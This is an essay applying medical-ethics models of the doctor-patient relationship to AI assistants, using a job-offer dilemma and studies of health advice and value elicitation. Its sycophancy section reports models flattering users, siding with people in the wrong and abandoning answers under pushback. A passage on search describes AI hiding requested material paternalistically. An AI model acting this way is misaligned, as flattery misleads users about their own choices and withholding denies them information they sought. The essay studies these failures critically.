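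An informative adviser could avoid this by reporting the panel's recommendation, because it is a fact that the panel made it. The Emanuels' informative doctor similarly tells the breast cancer patient that the National Cancer Institute had suggested chemotherapy could help women like her. Reporting expert advice makes the rule against recommendations less burdensome, but also easier to evade, because an adviser can steer a person by choosing which experts to cite.

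The Emanuels also object that the informative doctor does not fully care for patients, because caring requires kindness and an understanding of what the patient values and how the illness affects it. People may expect less concern from software than from a doctor, but an answer that ignores their situation still leaves out something they need, because the burden of a treatment such as chemotherapy depends on that situation.

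The Emanuels also complain that the informative model makes the medical profession more impersonal. Its ideal doctor is a subspecialist who supplies detailed facts and performs the procedure, so the model encourages a trend towards specialisation that they already disliked. The complaint doesn't apply well to a general-purpose assistant, which can explain a drug's side effects and then help the same user work out her sick pay. It could still apply to a hospital that left all explanation to an assistant and kept its doctors for procedures.

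### Second-order desires

The most important objection is to the model's account of autonomy as control over the decision. It uses the idea of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that the capacity to care about which desires move one to act is essential to being a person. On his account, the smoker lacks freedom of the will if she acts on the craving despite wishing to be rid of it. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor added that people judge their desires by their worth as well as their strength. Someone may give up revenge she would enjoy because she thinks it petty.

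The Emanuels argue that autonomy consists in being able to examine and change one's preferences, whereas the informative model treats a patient as autonomous if she controls the decision and her existing values determine it. People are often unsure what they want, illness can change what they want, and they can ask whether what they want is worth wanting. Examining preferences often takes discussion with other people. The informative doctor supplies facts and then waits for a choice, so the consultation leaves out this examination.

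The argument shows a real gap in the informative model. Suppose a user has told an assistant that she is trying to stop smoking, and at midnight she asks which nearby shop still sells cigarettes. An assistant that only supplies facts would give her the address and might mention nicotine gum as an option. But the informative model assumes that her values are already settled, so it gives the assistant no way to decide whether to help with her desire to quit or her desire to smoke.

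The Emanuels' argument does not establish their claim that the informative model is incompatible with second-order desires. A patient can take the facts home, think them over alone or with her sister, and return with a different view of what matters. Frankfurt's account is about how a person's desires relate to one another, and it does not require a professional to help her put them in order. The Emanuels write that this reflection takes place with people who know a person well. Few surgeons know their patients that well, and neither does an assistant that has seen one conversation. The argument shows that many people need more than facts, but not that the person who supplies the facts must also supply the rest. It is stronger for people who have nobody else to talk to.

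### The case for giving only the facts

The best defence of the informative model starts from the fact that people in the same society rank length of life, comfort, family, faith and work differently, and medical training does not teach anyone the correct ranking. The Emanuels present this as an objection to their own deliberative model. They quote the bioethicist Samuel Gorovitz, who argued that a physician able to repair a broken hand must repair it as well as possible, whatever the physician thinks of the patient's values.

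The model also protects against the expert's bias. Two women with the same cancer should not have different operations merely because one surgeon cares more about appearance than the other. If both surgeons supply the facts and keep their preferences to themselves, any difference in treatment should reflect what each woman values.

This defence is stronger for assistants than for doctors, because users' questions range well beyond health. The model also suits one-off encounters, such as a visit to a walk-in clinic, where the adviser has no chance to learn what the person values.

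But an adviser's preferences can influence a patient even if the adviser never states them. The informative doctor in the breast cancer case says that after lumpectomy without radiation the tumour returns in 30% to 40% of cases. It is equally true that the tumour stays away in 60% to 70%, and some patients would find that wording more encouraging. An adviser has to choose one wording or give both. A recommendation with reasons is easier for a patient to discount than a slanted list of facts, because she knows it is an opinion. The danger of bias is therefore a good reason to keep recommendations separate from evidence and label them clearly, but a weaker reason to forbid them.

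### From search results to a single answer

Coghlan and colleagues use search engines to show how much judgement is involved in supplying facts. In their Customer Servant and Librarian models, the search engine is meant to return what the searcher wants, and the two models differ in how much it infers beyond the words of the query. In the Journalist and Teacher models, the results also depend on a view of what the searcher ought to see. A Journalist adds accurate and balancing material, such as an article that debunks the conspiracy theory someone has searched for. A Teacher is meant to promote deeper understanding and good judgement, and it demotes or hides results it classes as false, harmful or merely superficial, even if they are exactly what the person asked for.

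Real systems already contain elements of all four roles. A library database that returns every document containing the chosen words works like a Customer Servant. Web search is mostly a Librarian, because it also uses location and what earlier users clicked on. Microsoft's Bing came closer to a Journalist in 2017, when it began to show several perspectives on questions such as whether hot yoga is good for you. An editor who pins the health authority's page to the top of the results for "covid cases today" acts as a Teacher.

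During the COVID-19 pandemic, one person looking for a vaccination might have typed "closest vaccine centre" and another "open covid clinic". A Customer Servant could have given them very different results, although they wanted the same thing. Coghlan and colleagues therefore suggest that a Librarian may respect autonomy better, even though it has to infer people's intentions and will sometimes get them wrong.

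Suppose someone searches for the claim that COVID-19 vaccination alters human DNA. A Customer Servant or Librarian may return pages that support the claim if the person seems to want them. A Journalist ranks accurate information higher and some of the false pages lower. A Teacher might fill the first few pages of results with expert sources, histories of vaccination panic and research on cognitive biases.

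Coghlan and colleagues think the Teacher's response looks disproportionate, since people trying to protect their families did not need a course in virology. The case for a Journalist is better and rests on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows restrictions on liberty only to prevent harm to others. Misinformed people could spread a contagious virus, so demoting false pages protected other people as well as the searcher. Critics can reply that some people read such pages out of curiosity or to refute them. The paper does not settle on one role.

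Coghlan and colleagues expect something like the Teacher to become the default for conversational search, for two reasons. First, a search engine shows a list that a dissatisfied reader can scroll down, while a system built on a language model usually composes a single answer of a few sentences or paragraphs and leaves out most of the material it could have used. Second, developers train these systems to refuse some requests.

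Coghlan and colleagues' Teacher differs from the teacher to whom the Emanuels compare the deliberative doctor. The Emanuels' teacher argues openly and lets the student decide, while a search engine in the Teacher role may hide material, and Coghlan and colleagues describe this role as in a sense the most paternalistic of the four. The prediction is plausible for refusals but less convincing for composed answers, because every answer, even a good doctor's, leaves things out. An assistant stays close to the informative role if it selects what a reasonable user would find significant, but becomes a Teacher if it selects what is meant to improve the user.

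An assistant must select which facts to supply, but a user who reads a composed answer cannot easily tell which kind of selection produced it, because she never sees what the assistant omitted. The assistant can make its selection easier to check by linking to sources and naming the main positions that the answer does not cover.

### What people do with the facts

People increasingly use AI when making the kind of decision the informative model was designed for. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek medical care, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Among users of AI health information, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

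Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether such information helps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in this control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups contributed 600 responses.

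The models did well at identifying the conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but much of that success disappeared once people were involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
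| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the other participants' odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care, which only 43% of all participants got right.

The first drop in the table suggests that the models did not receive enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's opening message gave only part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the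 participant told to seek emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The researchers treat this as inconsistency in the model, but sudden onset is also an important clue, and a doctor would probably have asked about it.

The second drop happened after a model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which was only slightly better than the models' suggestions. Participants had the right answer on the screen in most conversations but could not reliably pick it out.

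The study did not compare the informative model with the others, since nobody told the language models to avoid recommendations and some of them gave advice. But it counts against the assumption that a lay person lacks only facts. Participants also needed help deciding which symptoms to report and which suggestions to take seriously. An assistant can give both kinds of help within the informative model, by asking about symptoms and by saying which explanation is most likely or most dangerous, which is still a factual matter. A list that gives every possibility the same weight therefore informs people poorly.

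The results may not apply to real patients, who might be more careful than participants imagining an illness for £2.25, or too frightened to think clearly. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with more capable ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them will do better. When they had GPT-4o play the patients, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. Tests without human users could therefore overstate how much newer models help.

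*CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study used written cases, so it did not measure what users would have done with the advice. *CARE-Bench* also gives an example from May 2026 in which ChatGPT's answer contained relevant medical content but was unclear about what to do. A user with a possible emergency needs a plain instruction more than a complete explanation of her symptoms.

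### The informative answer to the job offer

For the woman with a job offer in another city and a father with early dementia, an informative assistant would start by asking about both salaries, the rent in each city, and whether her father lives alone or has other relatives nearby. It would also ask which country they live in, because the rules on paid care and legal authority depend on it.

It would then set out the money, the likely course of the illness and the cost of each kind of care, starting with the few facts most likely to affect the decision. Like a concerned guardian, it would mention legal authority over her father's affairs even though she did not ask, but it would do so because most people in her position would consider the point significant, which is the test in *Canterbury*. Once she had decided, it would draft the letter accepting or declining the job.

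This may be all she wants. If she had already decided to go as long as her father could get good care at home, the facts about care would be enough for her to choose, and an opinion about what daughters owe their parents would be intrusive.

But she may read the comparison and reply that she still does not know whether she wants the job or only thinks she should want it. The assistant could offer more facts, such as how people in similar positions felt about their choice a year later, if anyone has studied that, but these would be about other people rather than about what she wants.

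## The interpretive model: the assistant as interpreter of the user's values

In the interpretive model, the adviser supplies the facts, helps a person work out what they already value, and shows which option fits those values, without judging the values. It suits someone like the woman with the job offer, if she has the facts but still does not know whether she wants the job.

Emanuel and Emanuel compare the interpretive doctor to a cabinet minister advising a head of state. The minister supplies information, helps clarify the leader's aims and suggests ways to achieve them, but the leader decides. A head of state usually has other ministers who will object if one of them misreads her aims. Someone using an AI assistant may have no other adviser, in which case she has to notice any misreading herself.

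### How an interpreter works

The adviser begins with the facts, as in the informative model, because people often learn what they care about by seeing what they would have to give up. A patient may not know how much her appearance matters to her until a surgeon explains what a mastectomy removes.

The adviser then asks about the person's aims and commitments. Researchers call this value elicitation, which means finding out what a person cares about, and how much, through questions or from past behaviour. An assistant might ask the woman what she would do with the extra money and whether she has turned down a job like this before. Her answer about the earlier job is evidence of what she has done, which may differ from what she says she wants.

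The adviser reconstructs the person's values from the answers and ranks them. Suppose the woman says her career comes first, but also mentions that she has driven to her father's house every Sunday for two years and once left a job because it required too much travel. Her career may really come first, or she may be repeating what she thinks an ambitious person would say. These facts fit both readings, so the adviser has to interpret them.

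After reconstructing the person's values, the adviser can say which option fits them, and then asks the person to correct any misunderstanding. In the breast cancer case, the doctor asks, "Do I understand you?" The patient makes the final decision about which values, and which treatment, fit who she is.

But the doctor asks only after telling her that she has "too many new preoccupations" for months of chemotherapy. To correct the description of her values, she would also have to argue with the treatment advice. An assistant can avoid this by describing the user's values and waiting for a reply before it says which option fits those values.

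### Katz and the narrative self

The Emanuels find a version of this model in *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984) by Jay Katz, a psychoanalyst who taught at Yale Law School. Katz held the Freudian view that unconscious influences limit how well people know themselves, and therefore how far they can direct their own lives. He thought that conversation could reduce those limits, and that doctors and patients therefore both have a duty to reflect and to talk. For example, a patient who refuses an operation "because of the scar" may discover after a few questions that she is afraid of dying under anaesthetic, as her mother did.

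Katz's starting point also creates a problem for the final step, because if people don't fully know their own wishes, a patient's "yes" or "no" is weaker evidence of whether the doctor has understood her. But a doctor who dismissed her "no" as unconscious resistance could never learn that the interpretation was wrong.

The Emanuels think Katz's insight does not depend on Freud, and they cite two philosophers who reached similar conclusions by other arguments. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that people make sense of an action by placing it in a story, and that a person deciding what to do must know which story she is part of. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel argued that some attachments, such as those to family, partly make up who a person is. She discovers these attachments at least as much as she chooses them, and a friend who knows her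 well may see them more clearly than she does. This explains how an adviser could help, since there would be nothing for anyone else to find if values were simply choices.

Several stories can fit the same life. One story about the woman is that she has always looked after her family and would not be herself if she stopped. Another is that she has put off her own plans for twenty years and finally has a chance to carry them out. Both explain the Sunday visits, but they point to different decisions. MacIntyre and Sandel give an adviser no method for choosing between them, beyond seeing which one the woman recognises as hers. Language models can write a convincing version of either, so she should not take a well-written account of her life as a sign that it is correct.

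### The job offer in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the interpretation. Suppose the woman and the assistant agree on three things that matter to her and score each option on them from 0 to 10. They also give each of the three things a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the corresponding weight.

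| | Income | Time with father | Career | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.35, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 8 | 2 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.35 |
| Stay | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6.2 | 5.95 |

With the first weights, staying scores higher than moving, 6.2 to 6.0. If the assistant shifts 0.05 of the weight from her father to her career, moving scores higher, 6.35 to 5.95.

If the weight on income stays at 0.2 and the weight on time with her father is *w*, the weight on her career is 0.8 − *w*. Moving then scores 8.8 − 7*w* and staying scores 4.2 + 5*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 4.6 ÷ 12, or about 0.38. Staying scores higher if *w* is above that, and moving scores higher if it is below. If she tells the assistant that her father and her career matter "about equally", she could mean either set of weights, and hardly anyone knows their own priorities to within 0.05.

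So a small misreading of her values changes the advice, though by the same numbers it does her little harm. If the right weight on her father is 0.4 and the assistant uses 0.35, she moves and ends up 0.2 points worse off on a ten-point scale. If the right weight is 0.5, staying is worth 6.7 and moving only 5.3, so the same advice leaves her 1.4 points worse off. An assistant that calculates a near tie should tell her so, because naming a winner would suggest more precision than her answers can support.

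Changing a score can matter as much as changing a weight. If the new employer let her work from her present city for one week a month, the score for time with her father after moving might rise from 2 to 3. Moving would then score higher with the first set of weights, by 6.4 to 6.2, so she could learn more by emailing the employer to ask about this than by thinking further about what she values.

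The calculation also assumes that enough money or career success can make up for any loss of time with her father. But she might refuse any plan that left him without a daily visitor. No weight can represent that refusal, so the assistant has to ask separately whether there is anything she would not accept.

### Deciding what to ask

An assistant cannot ask about everything, so it needs a way to choose its questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve what the assistant does next. Suppose the assistant thinks the weight the woman gives her father is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.35. Without asking, its best advice is to move, which is worth 6.175 on average. If a question could reveal the right weight, the assistant would advise staying in one case and moving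 in the other, for an average of 6.275, so the question is worth 0.1 points. A question whose answer could not change the advice is worth nothing on this measure, unless it leads to another question that could. For example, learning that she has a brother might not change the advice by itself, but the assistant could then ask how much he is willing to do.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes how a language model can estimate this value. The model drafts several questions and lists what the user might have meant. For each possible meaning, it simulates the user's reply to each question, then scores the questions by how much the replies would help. Because the model writes the replies itself, it may undervalue a question whose answer it would not have predicted. The method also works best when the user already knows what she meant,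 as someone who asks about "the bank" does. It works less well for the woman with the job offer, who doesn't already know how much her career matters to her.

Models also differ in which information they seek. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies how these tendencies shape a series of questions, using a simulation that leaves out the questions' wording and the users' replies. An assistant that tends to ask more about work than about family could learn a lot about the woman's ambitions and little about her life with her father, even if every question was fair.

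Researchers can correct for such tendencies in an experiment. *Is That Clear?* (2026) used GPT-5 to write three candidate questions for each of 18 small decisions, then kept the one that two people rated best at bringing out a preference that could affect the decision. When the system didn't ask a question, it picked a preference at random. In ordinary use, nobody screens an assistant's questions, and when it doesn't ask one, it will probably assume the typical preference, which is harder for the user to notice than a random guess.

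### When the adviser speaks for the patient

The Emanuels' first objection to the interpretive model is that doctors may impose their own values while claiming to express the patient's. Specialists have little training in interpretation and little time for it. Patients who are ill and unsure of their own views may accept the doctor's account of those views. In practice, the model can then turn into paternalism, which the patient is less likely to resist because the doctor presents the decision as the patient's own.

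The speech the Emanuels wrote for the interpretive doctor shows how easily this happens. The doctor says radiation fights the cancer "without disfigurement", and "disfigurement" already implies a judgement about life after a mastectomy. The patient may have used the word herself, but the speech does not show that she did.

An assistant has more time than a doctor, since it can continue the conversation for as long as the user likes and resume it the next week. It is less clear whether it has the skill to interpret the user's values. In the interpretive dialogue that GPT-4 wrote for Zohny and colleagues, the doctor begins well by asking the breast cancer patient what matters most in her life. She mentions her divorce, her work and her children. The doctor then asks how she feels about "more aggressive treatments like chemotherapy", which might have worse side effects and disrupt her work.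 She says she is worried because she has heard it can be tough. The doctor summarizes this as a preference for avoiding chemotherapy "due to its severe side effects", and she replies that the summary is right.

In the printed passages, nobody tells the patient how chemotherapy might affect her survival. The doctor asks only about its burdens, so she naturally answers with a worry, which the summary then presents as a preference. GPT-4 wrote both the doctor's and the patient's parts, so her agreement is not evidence that a real patient would have agreed. It also invented her children, who do not appear in the Emanuels' case. An assistant that invents a detail about a real user could base its whole interpretation on it.

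Zohny and colleagues suggest that language models could become the main tool some patients use to explore their values. They also warn that such systems may reinforce patients' biases and unintentionally manipulate them. As a safeguard, the assistant can tie each part of its summary to something the user said. A user can more easily correct "You said you were worried about side effects, but we haven't discussed what the treatment could gain you" than "You prefer to avoid chemotherapy".

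### Preferences that the questions create

An adviser who imposes nothing may still face a deeper difficulty, because people partly construct their preferences as they answer questions about them. In a famous study published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic presented people with pairs of bets, one offering a high chance of a small win and the other a low chance of a larger one. Many people picked the safer bet when asked to choose, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when asked what each was worth. If they had been reporting a fixed preference, both questions should have produced the same ranking.

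The woman's answers could easily depend on the question in the same way. She might put her father first if asked what she would regret on his last birthday, but her career first if asked where she wants to be in ten years. Both questions are reasonable, and in the calculation above, a small difference between the answers would reverse the advice.

The extreme form of this objection, that the interpretive model has nothing to interpret, goes too far. The woman loved her father before anyone asked her about him, and no wording of the question is likely to persuade her otherwise. But she may not have settled how much progress at work she would give up for more time with him. The objection is strongest when a decision depends on such a tradeoff, and those are the decisions people most want an interpreter to help with.

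A preference that someone forms in conversation can still be her own. *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016), a paper on consent to technological risks, draws on the philosopher John Christman, who holds that a person remains autonomous as long as she can reflect adequately on the conditions that shaped her and accept them. On this view, the assistant's questions can influence her without undermining her autonomy, as long as she can see that they did. The assistant can ask about the same trade-off in two ways and show her both answers. If the answers agree, she has some reason to trust them, and if they differ, she has learned that her view is unsettled, which is more useful to her than a single confident summary.

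### Predicting what a patient would want

Some bioethicists want software to interpret the wishes of people who can no longer answer questions. When a patient loses the capacity to decide, the law in many countries calls for a substituted judgement from relatives. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into the question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives identify the patient's wishes only slightly more often than chance, according to research reviewed in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024).

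Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, their attitudes and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably have chosen, based on traits such as her age, religion and education. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group, and that even a correct prediction would not rest on her reasons.

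Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised version. They would fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller set of texts) on what the patient herself had written and done. This could include her emails, her medical records and her choices in experiments that make people trade one good against another. They describe a 26-year-old woman, S, who is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The personalised model might predict from her own writing that she would, even if the original predictor indicated that most young women like her would not.

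Their proposal was hypothetical in 2024. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report that other researchers have since built a similar prototype with somewhat different methods. Its average accuracy reached 70.6%, which its developers describe as at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy.

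Software that predicts what an unconscious patient would want follows the interpretive procedure except for the last step, in which the patient says whether she has been understood. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify such predictions. They suggest testing the software on people who can still decide, by comparing its predictions with their answers about imagined illnesses. This is probably the best test available, but the answers may depend on how the researchers describe the illness.

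Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised predictor faces a dilemma. If the patient's messages and records show what she would want, her family can read them directly. If they do not, the model will fall back on general patterns from its original training and express them in a style like hers. The family may then mistake a guess about people in general for her own view. Training also strips away context, such as whether she was joking. Marchegiani would instead have software search the patient's records and quote relevant statements, with their dates and sources.

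The dilemma is less clear-cut than it looks because evidence about a person comes in degrees. Fifty remarks about independence, none of them about feeding tubes, might together support a prediction that no single remark does. A family reading all fifty would still have to interpret them, and relatives' guesses were poor to begin with. Marchegiani's argument about checking is stronger. A relative who sees the remark and its date can object that S wrote it in a bad week, but has little basis for challenging a bare prediction.

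Some of this evidence fits AI assistants better than it fits predictors. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model with access to interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani objects that the researchers gave the model the interview transcripts directly instead of fine-tuning it on them. But an assistant usually works this way, from what the user has said in the conversation, and it can also ask the user whether it is right. A proposal by Ballantyne and Style, reported by Earp and colleagues, would likewise let people correct a predictor, by having it draft a living will that they can edit while they are still able to.

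### Flattery as interpretation

Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is especially hard to spot when the assistant acts as an interpreter, because its job is to describe the user's own view. Suppose the woman writes, "I've basically decided to take the job." A sycophantic assistant might reply that she clearly values growth and has learned to put herself first. But she wrote the sentence on impulse, perhaps to see how it looked, and the assistant has described it as a considered value.

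The best-known experiments on flattery in personal advice come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

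In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight turns, those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Participants often called affirming chatbots "objective" or "fair". In an exploratory analysis, the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which for the woman with the job offer would be her father's.

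These results do not show how flattery compares with a neutral interpretation, because the other chatbot disapproved of what participants had done. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral condition, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead participants to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ slightly from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the results suggest that some of the difference they found came from the other chatbot's disapproval.

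Ibrahim and colleagues' other findings are more troubling for the interpretive model. In their three-week study of 1,364 people, most participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. Yet the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it had no more information about them at the end than at the start. In another study, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that it had understood them best.

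A user who answers "yes" to "Do I understand you?" may therefore mean only that the assistant agreed with her. The assistant can check better by asking her what the summary left out, or by asking her to argue for the option she is leaning against. If the woman argues for staying with more feeling than she expected, the first summary was probably premature.

An assistant can also be too quick to give up its interpretation. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) reports earlier research in which follow-up questions as simple as "Are you sure?" led models to change their answers 46% of the time. A user has more authority over her own values than over matters of fact, so an assistant should usually give way when she corrects it. But if she only asks "Are you sure?", she hasn't corrected it, and the assistant should tell her which of her answers led to its interpretation so that she can decide whether they still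 hold.

Users often describe their problems in ways that make flattery more likely. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more so when users wrote in the first person. People usually describe personal dilemmas to an assistant in the first person, and often state what they have half decided. Most of these studies used models that are no longer the newest, and later ones may flatter less. The findings about flattery's effects on people are likely to hold for longer, since they depend on how people respond to agreement.

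### Values that deserve criticism

The Emanuels' second objection is that an interpreter who must not judge a patient's values cannot criticise values that deserve it. They point out that before prescribing drugs, doctors urge patients who smoke and have high cholesterol to quit and exercise, because they think these patients should value their health more. Doctors also urge patients with HIV to practise safer sex, mainly for the sake of other people. Most people expect this of a good doctor, and the interpretive model seems to rule it out.

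The model allows more criticism than the objection suggests. A doctor who reminds a smoker that she wants to quit is appealing to something she already values. An interpreter can also question whether a value is really the person's own. Spruit and colleagues mention evidence that expectations about gender roles have influenced women who consented to gynaecological procedures they did not really agree with. If the woman with the job offer says that a daughter has to stay, the assistant can ask whether she would expect the same of a son. She might say that she would, and that she accepts the duty.

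But suppose she says she plans to sell her father's house to pay for the move and tell him afterwards. If she has said she wants him to trust her, an interpretive assistant could point out the conflict. If she replies that his trust no longer matters to her, the assistant has no ground for objecting under this model, and would next work out which option fits her values.

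## The deliberative model: the assistant as partner in judging what to value

In the deliberative model, the adviser does everything an interpreter does and also argues for some values over others, while the person still decides. An AI assistant following this model could tell the woman with the job offer that selling her father's house without asking him would be wrong, even after she has said that his trust no longer matters to her. It could argue, for example, that the house is his home and that he can still form a view about losing it. She might answer that he has already told her to do whatever she thinks best with it, and the assistant would then have to reconsider.

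Emanuel and Emanuel prefer this model for doctors, with three limits: the doctor discusses only health-related values, persuades without coercing, and leaves the final decision to the patient.

A doctor who keeps to these limits cannot lecture a patient on politics or threaten to stop seeing a patient who keeps smoking. Winning the argument also does not count as consent, so a patient who has no reply to her surgeon's case for an operation can still refuse the operation.

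The restriction to health-related values is looser than it seems, because it lets the doctor discuss other values that affect the patient's care. In the breast cancer case, the deliberative doctor recommends a clinical trial partly on grounds of altruism. Altruism has little to do with the patient's own health, but it affects which treatment she receives. A patient's religion is likewise relevant if it forbids blood transfusions, as is her marriage if her husband would have to nurse her.

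### Autonomy as self-criticism

The Emanuels give six arguments for the model. The first relies on a claim they also used against the informative model, that autonomy requires people to examine their values as well as choose freely. A man who refuses hearing aids because he thinks they are for old people has chosen freely, but he may never have asked himself whether looking younger is worth missing what his grandchildren say.

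His doctor could ask him that question, but so could his wife. The argument still gives him a reason to talk to someone who will disagree with him, because people rarely notice assumptions they have always held.

The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu reached a similar position in 1995 with a different argument. He argued that some choices fail to express a patient's autonomy because they rest on mistaken judgements of value. He concluded that a doctor should form a view of what is best for the patient, all things considered, and argue for it rationally. Savulescu called this "rational non-interventional paternalism". It would not count as paternalism under the definition he and his colleagues used in 2024, which requires acting against a person's expressed preference, because the doctor does not impose the treatment.

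In *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, Savulescu and Momeyer (1997) extended the idea to consent. They argued that holding true beliefs promotes autonomy, and that information helps only if a person also thinks rationally about it. Suppose a patient has read the correct survival figures but still believes that cutting into a tumour always makes it spread. Her doctor has informed her, but Savulescu and Momeyer's view is that the doctor should also try to reason with her about that belief.

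A doctor can check the fact in this example against evidence. It is harder to say what would make a patient's values mistaken. A woman who would rather die at sixty than spend ten years on dialysis may have every fact right, and her doctor may still think she is wrong about what makes life worth living.

An anaesthetist who replied to Savulescu's 1995 paper accepted that doctors should say which course is medically best, but thought they should otherwise only help patients make their own choices. The anaesthetist also claimed that Savulescu's approach undermines the importance of patient choice. That seems too strong, because the patient can reject the doctor's argument. The proposal to limit doctors to judging what is medically best is more persuasive, because a judgement about what is best all things considered depends on the patient's job, family and plans, and a doctor who has met her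 twice knows little about these.

### Whose values the adviser promotes

The Emanuels discuss four objections to the deliberative model, two of which are also the main reasons for giving patients only the facts: doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other goods, and a patient's care would depend on the values of whichever doctor she saw.

The Emanuels reply that patients already choose doctors partly by their values. A pregnant woman may want an obstetrician who avoids routine prenatal tests, or one who strongly favours them. A heart patient may want a cardiologist who operates readily, or one who starts with diet and stress. They add that patients often change doctors because they dislike a doctor's attitude, whereas under the informative model the only reasons to leave would be the doctor's incompetence or ignorance.

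These examples show that doctors' values affect treatment and that patients care about them. They support telling patients what those values are, so that patients can choose a doctor who suits them. The woman who found an obstetrician who shared her view of prenatal testing avoided an argument about it. The examples give less support to arguing with patients who chose the wrong doctor or had no choice of doctor.

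Veatch, who had earlier proposed the contractual model, later decided that doctors were so biased towards medical interests that they should stop offering their guess at the best treatment. He thought patients should instead find doctors who share their outlook, an arrangement he called "deep value pairing". Savulescu replied in *Liberal rationalism and medical decision-making* (1997) that pairing makes sense if a thing is good for a person only because she values it. But if some states are good for people whether or not they want them, he argued, doctor and patient need to discuss the patient's circumstances and values rationally, and shared values cannot replace that discussion. Zohny and colleagues describe this "liberal rationalism" as an approximate example of the deliberative model.

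The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether there are truths about what is good for people. But even if there are, doctors may be no better than anyone else at finding them. If there are none, a patient could still gain from an adviser who doesn't share her outlook. Her values may conflict with one another or rest on a false belief about what life after surgery is like, and a like-minded doctor might miss the same problem.

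The Emanuels also argue that people expect doctors to promote health, for example by urging safer sex or less drinking, and that patients are often willing to change in response. But few people dispute the value at stake in these cases. Hardly anyone thinks that drinking is worth liver failure, and unsafe sex can harm someone else. The expectation is weaker when reasonable people disagree about the value. Many people would think a doctor was interfering if the doctor told a healthy sixty-year-old to give up mountaineering because no summit is worth the risk.

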